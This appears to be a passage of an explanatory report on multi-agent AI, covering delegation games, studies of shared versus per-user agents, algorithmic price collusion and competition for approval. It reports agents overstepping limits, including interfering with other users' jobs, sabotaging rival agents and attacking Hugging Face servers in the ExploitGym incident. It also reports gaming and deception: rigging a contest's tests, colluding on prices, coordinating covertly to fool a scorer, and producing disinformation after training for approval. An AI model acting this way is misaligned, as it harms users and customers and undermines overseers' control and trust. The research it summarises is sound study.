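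In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion takes 3 off the value of the motorway or 2 off the value of the beachfront. Each car therefore gets:

| | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the passengers value the routes as the cars do. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so two obedient and competent cars both take it, and their passengers get 3 each. If one car took the beachfront instead, its passenger would get 2 and the other would get 6, an average of 4. Neither passenger can solve this by giving their own car better instructions, because switching to the beachfront would lower that passenger's payoff from 3 to 2. The passengers would have to take turns, or sign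 a contract under which the one on the motorway pays the other.

The loss here is one point per passenger, but it can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly obedient and competent agents, with only two actions each, can leave their principals worse off by almost the whole range of possible payoffs.

### Four measures

Control and cooperation each depend on what the agents want and on how good they are at getting it. This gives four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

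- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. The calculation puts the agent's rewards and the principal's payoffs on a common scale and measures the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0. If a passenger valued the beachfront at 6 and the motorway at 2, with the same losses from congestion, the car above would score about 0.16.
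- Individual capability is how much of the available reward an agent gets, given what the others do. When the other car takes the motorway, the choice is between 3 and 2, so a car that chooses at random averages 2.5 and scores 0.5.
- Collective alignment is how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total. The two cars score about 0.35.
- Collective capability is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best joint result. Two cars that both take the motorway average 3 and score 0. If they manage to split up half the time, they average 3.5 and score 0.5.

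Sourbut and colleagues use these measures to limit how much the principals can lose. If every agent's rewards stand in the same proportion r to its principal's payoffs, the average loss compared with the best possible outcome is at most

$$\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)\;+\;r\,\bigl[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\bigr]$$

Here r converts the agents' rewards into the principals' payoffs. The first term accounts for poor individual alignment (IA), where m̂ is how strongly each of the n principals cares about the outcome and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. In the second term, w⋆ is the best average reward the agents could get, w₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the same average for agents that make mistakes. CC is collective capability. For two obedient cars that make no mistakes and never coordinate, only (1 − 0)(4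 − 3) = 1 remains, which is exactly what each passenger loses on average.

Collective alignment is missing from this formula because it instead limits how good the best joint outcome can be. Each passenger would most like to be alone on the motorway and get 6, but the best average the two can achieve is 4. If everyone wanted the same outcome, there would be no such gap.

The condition about proportions is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer builds an agent that multiplies all its user's gains and losses by ten. The agent still ranks every outcome as its user does, so it scores 1 for individual alignment. But if it joins a group of agents that cooperate perfectly by maximising their total reward, the group will favour that user over everyone else. A developer competing for customers might well want to sell such an agent.

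In small, randomly generated games, the principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also easier to estimate from observations, because if the agents' skill never changes, an observer may never see the better outcomes they missed. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests one part of this directly by checking whether an agent negotiates in its user's interest.

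### One agent for everyone, or one each

How much do separate agents lose in practice? Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own. They used up to five recent language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
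- Four programmers each want a correction added to shared software before a deadline, and there isn't time for all of them.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already full.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people place one joint food order or make one booking.

The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could message each other. The budget and software scores are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

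| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Shared software | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Shared software | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

In the joint orders, one user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

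The agents failed in different ways in each setting. When agents shared the computing budget, many did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the score counts finished work and not how the agents treated each other's users. A designer who selects agents by the group's total score may therefore choose ones that harm individual users.

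At the clinic, an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or self-care advice instead, and Opus 5 agents often booked a later day. Lack of information was only part of the problem. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book the patient in time. Opus 5 teams did better without messaging (81%) than with it (70%), probably because the clinic's shared notes already contained what they needed.

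In the joint orders, the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but often too late. In only 47 to 67% of runs was the request in the text that agent was working from when it ordered. Teams honoured the request 56 to 68% of the time when the agent had it before ordering, and 19 to 36% when it didn't. In most runs, at least one agent also changed the order in a way that went against the request. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person, as judged by a Claude model whose judgements nobody compared with human ones.

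### Fixes that worked in one place

Like the failures, the fixes differed from one setting to the next. For the computing budget, the researchers added a team leader with no jobs of its own. When they told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but teams of sixteen didn't. For the shared software, telling the agents the order of priority and cutting the last item raised both Claude models to 97% without a leader. At the clinic, the best instructions were to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. These brought Opus 5 teams to 95% and Sonnet 5 teams to 92%, well above the single agent.

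Having a leader made almost no difference to the joint orders. Software that blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages did help. When the researchers reran failed orders with this software, 73% succeeded for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran them without it.

Most of these remedies require someone with the authority to decide whose needs come first. A manager can rank four programmers' corrections, but nobody has that authority over strangers whose agents meet on a booking site, and Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that a leader exists there. The message check is easier to use among strangers because the site can impose it without taking sides.

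The comparison is also a little unfair to the teams, because the score measures the group's result while each agent worked for one user. An agent that pushed through an unimportant job may have served its own user well. A single agent for everyone is also not an option for a buyer and a seller, or for anyone else who wouldn't trust it to represent their interests.

Paliskara and colleagues have announced MAMUBench, a benchmark containing 74 of the scenarios. One run with teams of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so few researchers can afford to repeat the work.

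Agents can shirk even when they share an employer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) gave language-model agents joint projects, including a system for triaging patients with sepsis. Agents in teams checked less often for safety failures in the whole system, and more often ignored problems or treated them as someone else's responsibility. Having agents criticise each other's work did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did, much as the team leader helped with the computing budget.

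### Incompatible instructions

In *Worse Together*, the users' requests competed but left room for compromise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that left far less. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Each copy started with no information that the others existed. They had four hours per episode, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

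The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often recognised that the others simply had conflicting instructions, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

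However, more capable models weren't always gentler. Some Mythos agents locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. A truce can also fail the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest between the languages and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, while warning itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for, so the agents' cooperation created a control problem.

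Anthropic also found that copies of a model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously. When agents had to share a job queue with no other means of coordinating, they swamped it with requests, and in one run the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million. But agents that sell things can profit greatly from making the same choice.

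### Learning to keep prices high

Two shops that sell the same product can each win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. Keeping prices high is mutual cooperation for the shops, which face a repeated social dilemma, but collusion from their customers' point of view.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simple Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program saw the prices from the previous round and learned only from its own profit. The programs couldn't send messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. With a cost of 1 per unit, ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while a monopoly would have charged about 1.92. The researchers measured the programs' success by

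$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where π̄ is the average profit the programs earned, π^N the profit under competition and π^M the profit under monopoly. Over a wide range of settings, Δ was between 70 and 90%. Adding sellers weakened the effect without ending it.

To test whether the high prices only meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. It gained customers in that round, but its rival then cut its own price, and a short price war followed. Over the next few rounds, both programs raised their prices back to their earlier level.

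Suppose each program earns 10 per round at the high price, and a program that undercuts earns 14 for one round. If the price war then reduces its profit to 6, 7, 8 and 9 before it returns to 10, the program gains 4 and later loses 10. If each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, that loss is still worth about 9, so undercutting leaves the program worse off. The price war works like the retaliation in tit-for-tat, and the return to high prices is the reward for stopping. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or cared little about the future, most of the extra profit disappeared, as one would expect if the threat of a price war was holding prices up.

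### Would it happen in a real market?

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take over a thousand years if prices changed daily. A firm could train its program in a simulation first. But Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion broke down when trained programs met rivals they hadn't trained with. The programs had learned to collude with particular partners, much as the cooks in Overcooked learned to work with copies of themselves. In a real market, sellers may use different software and change it without notice.

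The point about training time largely does not apply to language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents based on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without any training in the game. Small changes to the wording of the instructions had a large effect on the price.

In Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel colluded, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Agents without a direct channel matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion, because competing sellers also match prices, and it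 harms customers only if the common price stays well above cost. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that agents running a simulated vending machine business colluded on prices and withheld refunds. Researchers at Harvard Business School had told them to maximise profits, but had neither encouraged nor forbidden misconduct.

The point about similarity still partly holds. Anthropic's sellers were all Claude models in nearly identical situations, and Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and developers. But a language model can draw on what its training text says about price wars even if it never trained with a rival, and many sellers may use the same few models.

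The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. This fits collusion better than more skilful pricing, which should also have helped a lone adopter. But the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software.

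Recent U.S. court cases concern a different arrangement, in which competitors use the same company's software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels had not broken competition law merely by licensing the same pricing program. That November, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and would allow RealPage to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts agreements to use a common pricing algorithm.

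None of these measures clearly covers programs that learn from public prices to punish undercutting. American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement, and Calvano and colleagues' programs never made one. A ban on pooling private data would not have affected them, because they used none.

### Giving up one's own task for the group

Agents can also collude against the people they work for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents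 then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they looked for a general way to fool it. Some of the experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, several agents volunteered to take down their own practice program to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, the agent could not restore the original.

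One agent coordinated much of this work and appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to take part. One recruiter argued that its target had already spoiled its chance of a good score, while the experiment could save hundreds of others, and ended with "please honor commit".

The sacrifice was therefore often smaller than it sounds, since a volunteer that expected to fail had little to lose. Even so, concern for its own score doesn't explain why an agent would use its last resources to help others. METR found that agents thought the shared research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". About 700 of them went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of clues about the scorer, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. The Cooperative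 AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI wasn't checking how agents got their flags, so the scorer they feared did not exist, and they could have received full marks by handing the flags in.

It is still uncertain why the agents behaved this way. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from the sociologist Or Rubin: training to be agreeable makes models give in to pressure, models imitate the solidarity in human writing, or some models have trained for shared rewards. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, so they could establish what the agents did more firmly than why they did it.

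In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for a related tendency under controlled conditions. Across seven settings, five leading models often behaved as if another model's welfare mattered to them. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, and both Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family. Cassel and colleagues point out that such regard could help agents cooperate usefully but also make misaligned agents more likely to work together. They don't know whether it contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

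In the delegation game's terms, the ExploitGym agents had considerable collective capability but poor individual alignment. Better cooperation between agents helps their principals only if the agents pursue what the principals want.

### Competing for people's approval

An agent that serves its principal too eagerly can harm the audience it is trying to win over. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for customers, voters and social media users. They showed two versions of a message, such as a sales pitch for the same product, to a simulated audience of language models playing people with different personalities. Each member explained its reaction and picked the version it preferred. El and Zou then trained the competing models on the winning messages, and in one variant also trained them to predict the audience's reactions.

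The abstract gives these changes, relative to the models before training:

| Setting | Competitive gain | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

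The models were instructed to stay truthful, but training rewarded only approval, and some false or exaggerated claims evidently won it. The near-tripling of disinformation in the last row looks dramatic partly because the figures are relative. If the starting rate was low, most posts could still be accurate.

The gains would probably not last if everyone trained this way. Vote shares add up to 100%, so if two equally matched candidates both use the method, neither gains votes, and voters get more disinformation from both. If only one of them stopped, that candidate would lose votes. This is a social dilemma among the people the agents act for, and their audience bears much of the loss.

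The experiment's main weakness is its simulated audience. The customers never receive the product, so they can't return it, complain or warn their friends, and a seller who lies to them loses nothing later. A real shop that depends on repeat business has more reason to be honest, and its sales figures would show some of the damage. Elections offer less protection, because few voters can check a claim about a policy before they vote. Language models may also be fooled by different things than people are. The experiment shows that training for approval can teach deception when the judges can't check what they hear, but its percentages don't predict how much real people would reward deception.
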